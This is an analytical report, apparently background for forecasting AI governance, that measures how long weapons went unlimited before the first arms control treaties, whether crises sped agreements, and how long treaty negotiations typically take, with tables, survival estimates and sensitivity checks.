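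Gas took much longer, with ten years and two months between the attack at Ypres and the Geneva Protocol of June 1925. The 1899 declaration already contained a ban, but the war showed that its wording was too weak. Even then, the new ban came about partly because delegates happened to be meeting in Geneva to discuss the arms trade. The protocol grew out of an American proposal to stop exports of gas.

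Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983, and in March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, about nine and a half years after the first attacks and nearly five after Halabja. A working group in Geneva had been discussing such a treaty since 1980, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already committed its parties to negotiate one. The attacks kept the subject urgent, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to condemn the use of gas. But inspection was the harder obstacle, and it eased mainly because the Cold War was ending. Bennett calls the convention's timing "flawless", which fits his broader finding that most treaties take decades and depend on the right political conditions.

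Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, most of them in the last three days of the war, and United Nations officials estimated that up to a million bomblets failed to explode. The convention banning cluster munitions opened for signature in December 2008. A campaign coalition had existed since 2003, and the Belgian parliament had voted for a national ban months before the war, but talks on a treaty began only after the war. In November 2006 a conference refused to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing states to Oslo for talks.

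| Shock | Agreement | Interval | What existed before the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo test, March 1954 | Limited test ban, 1963 | 9 years 5 months | No talks on testing |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, 1963 | 8 months | Earlier proposals and drafts |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited test ban, 1963 | 9 months | Talks since 1958 |
| Gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years 2 months | A ban on gas shells |
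| Iraqi gas, 1983 (Halabja, 1988) | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 9½ years (4 years 10 months) | Working group since 1980 |
| Cluster bombs in Lebanon, July–August 2006 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 2 years 4 months | Campaign and one national ban |

The test ban appears twice, once with an interval of nine years and once with an interval of nine months. Shocks seem to work quickly if we measure only from the last one before a signature, because this leaves out the earlier ones. For example, cluster munitions killed civilians in Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, but after those wars governments agreed only on rules for clearing unexploded weapons.

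A quick agreement can also weaken the concern that produced it. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by promising an ambitious programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty, by ending the most visible harm, reduced public pressure for a complete ban. States did not sign one until 1996.

### Shocks that led to no limit

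No event in the table shocked the world as much as the bombing of Hiroshima. In extracts reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the sense of crisis after 1945 made radical plans for international control respectable, but that support for them did not last. The Baruch Plan had failed within 17 months of the bombing. States did not agree to any binding limit on nuclear weapons until the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

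Some crises made agreement harder. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the test ban talks collapsed and did not recover before Eisenhower left office. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border in Berlin, at the height of the superpowers' confrontation over the city. The next month the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests after a pause of nearly three years. The United States resumed testing underground that same month, and in the atmosphere the following April.

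It is hard to say whether the 1961 Berlin crisis helped bring about the test ban treaty, which came only two years later. Cameron treats the Cuban missile crisis as the culmination of the Berlin standoffs and thinks the whole series pushed leaders towards arms control, which would mean Berlin contributed to the treaty. A narrower reading is that Berlin set off a burst of testing, and that it took a different crisis, Cuba, to bring about the treaty.

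The war scare of 1983 has a similar problem, and it may not have been a crisis. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and many writers have since claimed that Soviet leaders nearly mistook it for a real attack. Buchleiter, citing declassified documents, reports that Warsaw Pact leaders did not seriously expect an attack. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that experts disagree more widely about which incidents count as near misses.

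Whatever the Soviet leaders believed, talks stopped. That same month their negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because new American missiles were arriving in Europe, and arms talks did not resume until March 1985. The INF Treaty came four years and one month after the exercise. Several other things could explain the change:

- Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks quotes minutes from December 1984 in which he calls this his goal.
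- Gorbachev took power in March 1985. *The Strategic Concept*, a book chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, links the advances of 1985 to 1988 to his meetings with Reagan.
- The peace movement changed Reagan's public position, according to The Nation (2025).

None of these explanations needs the war scare, although none rules out some influence from it.

The war in Ukraine is a rarer kind of test because Buchleiter made his case for optimism before the outcome was known. In October 2022, he argued that Russia's nuclear threats might eventually revive arms control, as the Cuban missile crisis had, though he thought the chances were better under a successor to Putin. Four years later, no new limit had followed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but when asked about the treaty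 in January 2026, Trump replied, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute, and the treaty expired the next month.

### Agreements without a crisis

The two tables of case histories list 20 first limits on weapons or activities. By a rough count, only three came within five years of a sudden event that raised alarm about what was being limited. These were the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, the Non-Proliferation Treaty after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the cluster munitions convention after the 2006 Lebanon war. The INF Treaty is a fourth if the 1983 war scare counts. Extending the window to ten years and counting from the end of the First World War adds the 1925 bans on gas and germ weapons, which were a single agreement.

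These are judgement calls. Someone else might count the exposure of American rainmaking in Vietnam, or the sale of the first blinding lasers, as a crisis. But even a generous count would leave out the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed, the limits on battleships, and the first caps on long-range missiles. States agreed to these to save money, avoid an arms race or keep weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them.

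In another extract in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, Scharre suggests that a ban can come early, without a disaster, because when nobody knows how useful a weapon will be, governments may prefer to give it up rather than risk an arms race over it. Blinding lasers fit this argument. He also gives the opposite argument, that states may not grasp how terrible a weapon is until they see it in battle, which fits the history of gas.

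### The cases that agreements leave out

Bennett studied ten treaties in detail and chose them partly for their wide ratification and good compliance. This is a sensible way to learn how successful treaties come about, but it can't show whether crises cause them. To test that, we also need crises that led to no treaty, and quiet periods both with and without a treaty. We can sort all these cases into a four-cell table by whether there was a crisis and whether there was a treaty. Each case is one weapon over one five-year period.

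| | Limit signed | No limit signed |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis over the weapon | a | b |
| No crisis | c | d |

A study of signed agreements sees only a and c. From these it can calculate the share of agreements that followed a crisis:

a ÷ (a + c)

A forecaster needs to compare two other figures, the chance of an agreement after a crisis and the chance without one:

a ÷ (a + b) and c ÷ (c + d)

Most agreements can follow a crisis even when crises don't make agreements more likely. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 periods contain a crisis, and states sign limits in 8 of those 80 and in 2 of the 20 quiet periods. Eight of the ten agreements followed a crisis, but the chance of an agreement was 10 percent whether or not there was one.

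*Version 16* of the International Crisis Behavior project's academic database lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. Almost every treaty since 1918 has therefore closely followed some crisis. Most of those crises had nothing to do with the weapon the treaty covered, so a fair test would have to count only those that did.

Together, the ICB list and Kreps's list of agreements proposed since 1945 could fill in much of the table, but apparently nobody has combined them for this purpose. Combining them would not settle the question, because bad relations between states cause crises and also block treaties. A low success rate after crises might reflect only the hostility that came before them.

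The closest statistical work is the Rochester thesis *Arms control agreements*, which finds that arms-limiting treaties come in calm years. This can still fit the idea that treaties need a shock, because the thesis measures general tension over several years, and calm can follow a single crisis. The hotline and test ban agreements both came during such a calm.

The most direct test so far is a historical study, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (Bidgood, 2024), which examined what leaders did after nuclear crises. It found that the evidence does not support the theory that a crisis serves as a "wakeup call" and leads to arms control. Bidgood explains the results further in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025). Arms control followed only some crises, and in those cases the leaders had already believed in it. Kennedy had supported arms control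 long before the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave him a better opportunity to pursue it. A president who puts more faith in deterrence might respond to the next crisis by building more weapons.

Her argument works better for Kennedy than for Khrushchev. By Cameron's account, the crisis changed Khrushchev's mind, because failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation had run its course. A treaty between rivals needs both to agree, so it may be enough for a crisis to change the mind of the one who was holding out.

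### Shared dangers and a rival's lead

A shock can show rivals a shared danger, or it can show one of them that it has fallen behind. For the United States, the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 was mainly a sign that it had fallen behind. Five months later, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the American government expanded its missile programmes.

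A rough test of whether a crisis revealed a shared danger is whether having more of the weapon would have protected the victim. More hydrogen bombs would not have protected anyone from the fallout of the Bravo test, so a ban on tests was an obvious answer. After Sputnik, building more missiles did look like an answer. The test has to be applied before governments respond, because once they have signed a treaty it is too easy to conclude that the danger must have been shared.

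Governments can also react differently to the same event. China's nuclear test in 1964 made both superpowers more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1966 they had settled their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO, in a deal that CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls critical but often overlooked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed three years and eight months after the test. India saw that a hostile neighbour now had nuclear weapons and moved towards developing its own.

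The Cuban missile crisis pushed the same leaders toward both arms control and a military buildup. In November 1962, while he was still exploring a settlement, Kennedy told the West German chancellor that the United States had got its way because its forces were superior, and that the West should strengthen them. McNamara later told the chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces under the test ban. The Soviet Union built up its missiles for the rest of the decade.

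### The case for waiting on an AI crisis, and the replies

The fullest argument for crisis-driven AI governance is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026). They do not want a crisis, but they think binding agreement is close to impossible without one, because the United States will not constrain its companies and China will not let outsiders examine its models. They argue that a financial collapse, a deadly mistake by autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system could change that. Leaders would have to decide quickly, the usual opponents would find it harder to block action, and doing nothing would become worse than cooperating. The opportunity would be short, so they say governments should prepare draft treaties, emergency contacts and technical institutes in advance.

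States moved quickly after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, signing two conventions, on early warning and emergency assistance, exactly five months later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so negotiators had something to work from. Similarly, after a gas attack killed hundreds of people at Ghouta in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within 24 days, under threat of American air strikes. That speed was possible only because the convention already existed.

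The paper's other cases give less reason to hope for a treaty. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues regard this as the strongest success, but national regulators choose whether to adopt the Basel rules, which do not bind states under international law. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl are binding but did not limit any country's reactors.

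The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its cyber defences, but Wilkinson and colleagues found little international change, because no institution had the authority or the plans to act. They credit the attack with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, though the United Nations norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. The later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments vague or non-binding.

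The authors infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and trusted experts and working institutions already exist. Equal harm is close to the idea of a shared danger. A banking failure caused by AI trading systems in New York and Shanghai on the same day might meet that condition. If one country's model defeated another country's defences in a cyberattack, the harm would be unequal, and the victim would probably respond first by building a better model.

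The first reply to the Chatham House argument is that a crisis can lead to more arming instead of a binding limit. The Berlin and Sputnik crises support this, as does Bidgood's research. The Chatham House paper partly accepts the point, warning that crises have not reliably produced good governance. But its three case studies, none about limiting a weapon, can't show how often each outcome follows a crisis.

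The second reply is that the first AI disaster may come too late for an agreement to help. After gas killed thousands of soldiers at Ypres, governments still had ten years to argue about a new protocol. They might not have that time if an AI system escaped human control. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the related concern that AI may not cause a visible catastrophe before governments need to act, whereas everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

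Even a disaster that leaves time to negotiate may come after the technology has spread. Dozens of countries already had cluster munitions when their use in Lebanon caused a scandal, and the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty that followed. A limit on frontier models that left out the United States and China would not apply in the countries where companies build most of those models.

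## The distribution of lags across weapons

Crises explain the timing of only some agreements, but the case histories can still show how long weapons usually go without a limit. The two tables and the row on exploding bullets contain 21 first limits. The medians and percentages below were calculated for this report from those rows, and they are rough guides because the set is small and hand-picked.

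### How long the first limits took

Four preventive agreements have no numerical lag, but they can go at the bottom of the ranking because a median depends only on the order of the lags. Missile defences, with a lag of about zero to four years, count as two years.

| When states signed the first limit | Number | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone fielded the weapon | 6 | 29% | 29% |
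| 0 to 10 years after fielding | 5 | 24% | 52% |
| 11 to 25 years after | 6 | 29% | 81% |
| More than 25 years after | 4 | 19% | 100% |

The median lag is 10 years, and the range is −15 to 119. No first limit has a lag between 31 and 65 years, but this gap may result from the choice of starting dates, since the alternative dates would put landmines at 42 years and bombing from balloons at 50. The gap therefore may not mean that governments either act within a generation or wait for two or more.

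The six preventive agreements provide little evidence about weapons already in service. The other 15 lags have a median of 16 years and a mean of 28. The mean is higher because the lags for submarines, cluster munitions and mines were so long.

Lags do not seem to have shortened over time. Among those 15, the median is about 13 years for weapons fielded before 1945 and 18 years for weapons and activities that date from 1945 or later. The longest lag is 119 years in the earlier group and 30 in the later one, but this comparison is unfair because nothing fielded since 1945 is old enough to have a lag of 119 years.

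Bans on possession took far longer. States have agreed to six: on intermediate-range missiles after 30 years, germ weapons after 57, cluster munitions after 68, nuclear weapons after 72, chemical weapons after 79 and mines after 135. The median lag is 70 years. The main possessors stayed out of the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, so only the other three bound them.

### Possessors and types of limit

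| Group | First limits | Median lag in years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possessors at signature** | | | |
| None | 6 | Before fielding | All before fielding |
| One to five | 9 | 13 | About 0 to 30 |
| Six or more | 6 | 41 | 6 to 119 |
| **Type of limit** | | | |
| Deployment in places nobody had armed | 3 | Before fielding | All before fielding |
| Use | 10 | 8 | −15 to 119 |
| Numbers | 4 | 14.5 | About 0 to 21 |
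| Testing or spread | 2 | 20.5 | 18 to 23 |
| Possession | 2 | 49 | 30 to 68 |

The lag rises steeply with the number of possessors, but part of that rise is automatic, because a weapon that nobody has cannot have a positive lag and an older weapon has had more time to spread. Exploding bullets and gas are exceptions. Both spread to many armies within a few years and still came under limits after 6 and 11 years respectively, so a large number of possessors does not rule out a quick agreement, at least on a weapon's use.

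The order of the types is more reliable than the exact medians, since two of the groups have only two cases each. Rules on use came sooner than bans on possession, and the six possession bans listed above fit this pattern.

### Weapons without a treaty of their own

The 21 rows leave out every weapon that states never limited. Machine guns are the oldest clear example. Hariri and Wingender date the first hand-cranked guns to the early 1860s (their appendix misprints this as the 1960s). The automatic gun followed in 1884 and reached European armies around 1890. Hariri and Wingender assume every state had machine guns by 1945. No binding agreement has capped or banned them, so the lag is at least 136 years counting from the automatic gun, or more than 160 counting from the hand-cranked one.

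Tanks are harder to classify. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* explains that the 1990 agreement set equal limits on five kinds of weapon that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could deploy between the Atlantic and the Urals, so Soviet tanks east of the Urals did not count. According to SIPRI, the ceilings applied to each group of states as a whole. Russia withdrew in 2023. NATO members then suspended their obligations, although Germany said it would keep to its national limits, as PBS reported.

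Lags also differ widely among weapons covered by the same treaty. The attack helicopter dates from 1967, so its lag is 23 years, compared with 74 for the tank. Field guns light enough to move around a battlefield go back to the French invasion of Italy in 1494, which would make their lag 496 years. The end of the Cold War determined when the treaty was signed, and the age of the weapons had very little influence.

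The main calculation treats tanks as still without a limit after 110 years, because the 1990 treaty covered only one region and the tank row is about tanks in general. This is a little inconsistent, since the Antarctic Treaty also covered one region and counts as a first limit, but the Antarctic row is only about Antarctica. A later test treats tanks as limited in 1990.

Armed drones are the youngest of the three examples. Hariri and Wingender date them from 1995, when the American Predator entered service, but the Predator was a surveillance aircraft that carried no missiles until 2001. Counting from 2001 makes the armed drone 25 years old. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) notes that Palestinians began reporting strikes by Israeli drones in 2004. ("MALE" stands for medium altitude, long endurance, and covers large reusable aircraft but not one-way attack drones.)

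Some existing treaties cover what a drone carries. The mine ban, for example, binds its members whether a soldier buries a mine or a drone drops it. But no binding agreement deals specifically with drones themselves. In October 2026, 85 civil society groups asked governments at the United Nations to begin work on new international standards, according to Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026). They asked for a "policy process" on drones in general, and for legal negotiations only on autonomous weapons.

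Other weapons, such as anti-satellite weapons, could be added to this list. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos 2023) charts tests of these weapons by the United States, Russia, China and India from 1959 onwards. Tests do not count as fielding here, however, so it would be hard to choose a starting year. The United States and the Soviet Union also refrained from deploying them widely, although they had signed no agreement to do so.

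### Adding the censored cases

The Kaplan–Meier procedure from the earlier made-up example also works on the real cases. As a formula, the share of weapons still without a limit after t years is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of weapons still under observation just before a signing, and d is the number of weapons limited by that signing. When a weapon with no agreement drops out of n, S does not change, but each later signing lowers S by more than it otherwise would.

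The worked example below uses eleven non-nuclear weapons. Eight came under their first limit only after someone had fielded or used them, and the other three are machine guns, tanks and armed drones. Gas is missing because its first limit came before its first use.

| Years since fielding | Weapons under observation | What happens | Share without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Limit on expanding bullets | 10/11 = 0.91 |
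| 6 | 10 | Limit on exploding bullets | 0.91 × 9/10 = 0.82 |
| 10 | 9 | Limits on hostile weather and germ weapons | 0.82 × 7/9 = 0.64 |
| 16 | 7 | Limit on battleships | 0.64 × 6/7 = 0.55 |
| 25 | 6 | Armed drones drop out, with no limit | 0.55 |
| 66 | 5 | Limit on submarines | 0.55 × 4/5 = 0.44 |
| 68 | 4 | Limit on cluster munitions | 0.44 × 3/4 = 0.33 |
| 110 | 3 | Tanks drop out, with no limit | 0.33 |
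| 119 | 2 | Limit on mines | 0.33 × 1/2 = 0.16 |
| 136 | 1 | Machine guns drop out, with no limit | 0.16 |

The median lag for the eight weapons with a limit is 13 years. Including the three weapons without one raises the estimated median to 66 years, when the share of weapons still without a limit falls to half.

That jump deserves little weight. The share stands at 0.55 from year 16 to year 66, just above half, so a tiny change can move the median by 50 years. Without machine guns, the share reaches exactly half at year 16. Even if the eleven cases were independent, the standard error at year 16 would be √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 11), or about 15 percentage points, which gives a conventional 95 percent range for the true share of about 25 to 84 percent.

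The estimate is steadier with the larger set. Adding the same three weapons to all 15 limits that came after fielding makes 18 cases, and the share without a limit falls to half at year 18, compared with a simple median of 16 years. Counting the six preventive agreements as limits in place at year zero brings the total to 24 cases, half of which have a limit by year 11.

The chance of a first limit also varies with a weapon's age. Of the 18 cases, 5 (28 percent) came under a limit in the first ten years. Of the remaining 13, 6 (46 percent) did so by year 25. Armed drones are no more than 25 years old, so they drop out of the count at that point. Of the six cases left, only intermediate-range missiles came under a limit in the next 40 years. Judging from this small record, a weapon with no treaty after 25 years is likely to go without one for a long time.

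Hariri and Wingender face a similar problem with states that have not yet adopted a weapon. For their map of national averages, they assume a lag of 50 years for these states and cap longer lags at 50. This rule is reasonable for comparing countries, but applying it to agreements would lower the mean lag from 28 years to 26, even though it would add the three weapons that no agreement limits. The mean would fall because the rule would also shorten the lags for submarines, cluster munitions and mines.

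### Which choices change the result

The next table shows the two main calculations repeated with one analytical choice changed at a time. The first results column gives the median lag for signed limits, including preventive ones. The second gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate for weapons and activities already fielded.

| Change | Median of signed limits | Estimate with censored cases |
|---|---|---|
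| None | 10 | 18 |
| Start submarines at 1900 and mines at 1939 | 10 | 18 |
| Count tanks as limited in 1990 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Merge agreements signed as a package | 10.5 | 23 |
| Also merge the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed | 16 | 23 |
| Drop the limits that failed (gas shells, submarines, the 1980 rules on mines) | 10 | 16 |
| Add seven kinds of small arms as separate unlimited weapons | 10 | 66 |

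Disputed start dates have a limited effect. Moving them later cuts the lag for submarines from 66 years to 30 and the lag for mines from 119 to 42, but both remain above the median. The small example is more sensitive to this change, which lowers its estimate from 66 years to 30.

The merged packages are the three declarations of 1899, the gas and germ bans of 1925, and the two missile agreements of 1972. Each has the median lag of its members. Merging makes sense because each group came from a single conference or summit, and counting its members separately would overstate the evidence. The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed, places nobody had armed, are a weaker candidate for merging because they came years apart. But they are still related, since the space treaty followed the Antarctic model and the superpowers were the chief negotiators of the space and seabed treaties.

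Excluding the agreements that failed barely changes the typical lag, because they include cases from both the short and long ends of the range.

The last row of the table makes by far the biggest difference. Counting all seven of Hariri and Wingender's small arms separately, from the flintlock musket to the assault rifle, raises the estimate from 18 years to 66. That is too high, because several of those weapons went out of service within a few decades, and there is no need for a treaty on guns that armies no longer use. Counting only machine guns, tanks and drones makes the estimate too low. The true number of comparable weapons that no agreement limits is unknown, and no statistical method can determine it.

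### Objections to the reference class

This uncertainty is a form of selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the result. The limited weapons are in the set because governments took an interest in limiting them, and the three unlimited ones because they are familiar examples, so neither group is a random sample of all weapons.

This problem is worse for preventive agreements. Three of the six cover Antarctica, space and the seabed, and nobody keeps a list of places that governments never armed and never discussed, so there is no total to compare those three successes with. Adding a 1980 ban on weapons that leave fragments invisible to X-rays, which Scharre and Lamberth count as successful, would raise the preventive share from 6 of 21 to 7 of 22. Dropping the Antarctica, space and seabed agreements instead would cut it to 3 of 18. The share signed before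 fielding can therefore be anywhere from 17 to 32 percent depending on which agreements are counted, even if every date is accepted.

The cases also depend on one another. Nine of the 21 first limits concern nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them or defend against them, and Washington and Moscow took part in all nine. Better relations between them could produce several agreements at once. The 21 cases therefore provide less evidence than 21 independent cases would, and the standard error given earlier is too small.

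Another objection is that the starting points may not match. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that gas and nuclear weapons are poor comparisons for transformative AI because governments could see those weapons in use before they wrote the main treaties. The paper assumes that rules on AI would have to come before deployment. On that view, the relevant period starts with credible evidence of a dangerous capability and ends when someone deploys it. The paper acknowledges that it compares observed intervals with a guess about a period that has not ended. The objection is fair, but it mainly concerns how soon governments would have to reach an agreement for it to be useful. Governments could still miss that deadline, and the historical lags show how often they have been slow.

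### Adoption share as an alternative clock

Lags measured in calendar years can also mislead when technologies spread at different speeds. Suppose two weapons follow the logistic curve used earlier and every state would eventually have both, but one spreads twice as fast. Half of all states have the slower weapon after 20 years and the faster one after 10. In year 16, 31 percent of states have the slower weapon and 92 percent have the faster one. Treaties signed that year would both have a lag of 16 years, but only the treaty on the slower weapon could still stop it from reaching most states.

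The breech-loading rifle shows the same thing within a single case. Prussia issued it to soldiers in 1848. A treaty in 1864, 16 years later, would have required only Prussia and a few allies to give up a weapon they had. By 1870, just six years after that, nearly every army had the rifle and would have had to give it up.

Among more recent weapons, armed drones spread to nearly ten times as many states as nuclear weapons did in about the same time. Five states had declared nuclear weapons when governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 23 years after the first bomb. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counts 48 states with large armed drones in March 2025, 24 years after the Predator first carried missiles.

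Most of that spread was recent. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* reports that 22 countries acquired such drones after the start of 2021, more than doubling the total. Four-year talks that opened then would have ended with more than twice as many possessors as they started with. Turkey is now the main exporter, and transfers of military drones to Africa rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards, according to CNAS (2024). Drone Wars UK reports that since the March 2025 count, Kuwait, Croatia and Malaysia have received their first armed drones.

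Few of the case histories give the figures needed to calculate an adoption share, so the table below uses the number of possessors. It tracks the 21 first limits and the three weapons that no agreement limits as the number of possessors grows.

| Possessors | Cases still without a limit at this stage | First limits signed at this stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| One to five | 18 | 9 | 50% |
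| Six or more | 9 | 6 | 67% so far |

States signed 15 of the 21 first limits when five or fewer of them had the weapon. This fits a finding by the legal scholar Sean Watts, whom Scharre and Lamberth cite, that weapons tend to be harder to regulate once armies have deployed them widely. The 67 percent in the last row is weak evidence against him because that stage is open-ended. It includes the mine, which went 119 years without a limit, and two of the six limits in that stage failed.

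The figures for the later stages depend heavily on which unlimited weapons are in the set. With the seven small arms added, the share falls to 36 percent for one to five possessors and 38 percent for six or more, and the apparent rise almost disappears. The possessor clock shows that most first limits came before a weapon had spread widely. It cannot show that a weapon with few possessors is likely to be limited, because every weapon, including those never limited, passes through a period when only a few states have it. Governments tried and failed to agree on a ban in 1946, when only one state had the atomic bomb, and in 1970, when only one had deployed multiple-warhead missiles.

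## How long negotiations take

The lag between a weapon's first use and a treaty mixes years when governments were negotiating with years when they were not. Separating them matters for a forecast, because better diplomacy can speed up talks but may do nothing about the wait before they open. With the time a treaty needs to become law, there are three parts:

Years from first fielding to entry into force = W + N + R

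The time an arms control agreement takes can be divided into the wait before serious talks (W), the length of the talks (N), and the period from signature to entry into force (R). The lag defined earlier ends at signature, so it equals W + N. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the wait was 20 years, the talks took three years, and entry into force came 20 months after signature. Most of the research concerns the length of the talks.

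### Five reference classes

In a 2023 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest used past negotiations as a starting point for forecasting an AI agreement between the United States and China. Guest used five reference classes and weighted them by judgement.

| Reference class | Clock runs from | Clock runs to | Mean years | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
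| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms | Start of formal talks | Signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks | Signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements of richer states | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal | Signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
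| Those on security that a great power proposed | First written proposal | Signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| **Total** | | | | 100% | **4.54** |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. The choice of weights makes little difference, since equal weights give 4.6. The safeguards class has a fifth of the weight but supplies 41 percent of the total. Without it, the average of the other four classes is about 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.8).

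There is a good case for leaving out safeguards agreements, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges such members to conclude one and allows them 18 months from the start of talks to bring it into force. The mean of 9.4 years therefore mainly shows how long governments put off a duty they had already accepted. It also includes ratification, which the figures for the other classes exclude. Still, the class is useful because it shows that inspection arrangements can take years longer than the treaty that requires them.

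The classes also overlap. Every agreement in the last class is in the multilateral class too, and some nuclear treaties probably appear in three classes. Guest acknowledges the overlap and warns that the spread of the combined data, 90 percent of which falls between 2.1 and 9.4 years, looks narrower than it should.

### What counts as the start

Guest's two multilateral classes come from a single dataset, which Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*. It covers 170 agreements on many subjects and records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011) used 168 of them in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* to test what prolongs talks. Security negotiations lasted longer when an intergovernmental organisation, such as a UN body, had made the first proposal,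 but negotiations on other subjects were shorter when one had.

Starting the clock at the first written proposal should make these negotiations look slower, because a proposal can lie around for years before anyone discusses it. Yet these two classes have the lowest means of the five. Many of the agreements have nothing to do with weapons, which may be part of the reason. Trade deals, for comparison, are faster still: 88 regional agreements took 28 months on average, according to Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*

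The measured length of a single treaty's negotiations can vary threefold depending on the starting point. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. Bennett dates the start of formal negotiations to 1984, which gives eight years. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 12 years. The total is 24 years if the count starts in 1968, when the Geneva negotiators received a draft convention that Bennett lists as the first official proposal.

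Bennett's ten treaties took a median of two years and an average of 2.5 years to negotiate, based on the rough dates in the study's database. Those figures are probably a little low, because the database dates the limited test ban talks from 1962, but the three powers had been negotiating since October 1958.

How long a treaty is meant to last also affects how long it takes to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with an end date and other short-term agreements. Governments probably hold out for better terms on a permanent agreement because a bad one does more harm if it never expires. Negotiators in a hurry could therefore agree on a limit for five years, as the superpowers did with their missile freeze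 in 1972, but they would soon have to negotiate again.

### Talks that failed

All five of Guest's classes contain only completed agreements. Leaving out failed talks biases the average, just as leaving out weapons without a treaty shortens the typical lag.

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) covers 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010. Of these, 35 produced an agreement and eight did not, a success rate of 81 percent (the paper's text gives 78). The talks lasted between one and 17 years, with durations rounded up to whole years. About three-quarters ended within four years, whether they succeeded or failed. Of those that ended in the next six years, only about half succeeded.

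Nelson infers that negotiators should aim to finish within four years and that governments may want to scale back their efforts after that. I doubt the advice to scale back. Long talks may fail more often because their subjects are harder, and scaling back would not make them easier. Governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention well after the fourth year of talks, by any of the three counts.

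The success rate of 81 percent is also generous, because it counts any agreement the parties reached, including SALT II, which never took effect. Ten of the 34 agreements with data on legal status were not binding. The dataset leaves out negotiations without the United States and the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which campaign groups had promoted. Success rates varied by subject, from five out of five for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons to four out of seven for limits on testing them, though these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

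Failed talks add to the time governments spend negotiating for each agreement they reach. If failed talks last about as long as successful ones, as Nelson's curves suggest, that time is 3.3 ÷ 0.81, or about 4.1, years. This is only a rough correction because it combines two different samples.

The longest failure was the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over armies in Europe. They met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 and signed nothing. Nelson blames a lack of interest among senior leaders, little sense of threat, and proposals that would have done little about a surprise attack. New talks on conventional forces opened in March 1989, weeks after the old ones closed, and produced a treaty in November 1990. The diplomats had learned a good deal in Vienna, but the main change was that Gorbachev had decided to cut his forces.

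Nelson counts these as two negotiations, a long failure and a success that took 20 months, but they could also be counted as a single success that took 17 years. Counting only the final round also makes the comprehensive test ban look quicker to negotiate, because American, British and Soviet negotiators had worked on one in the late 1970s and given up.

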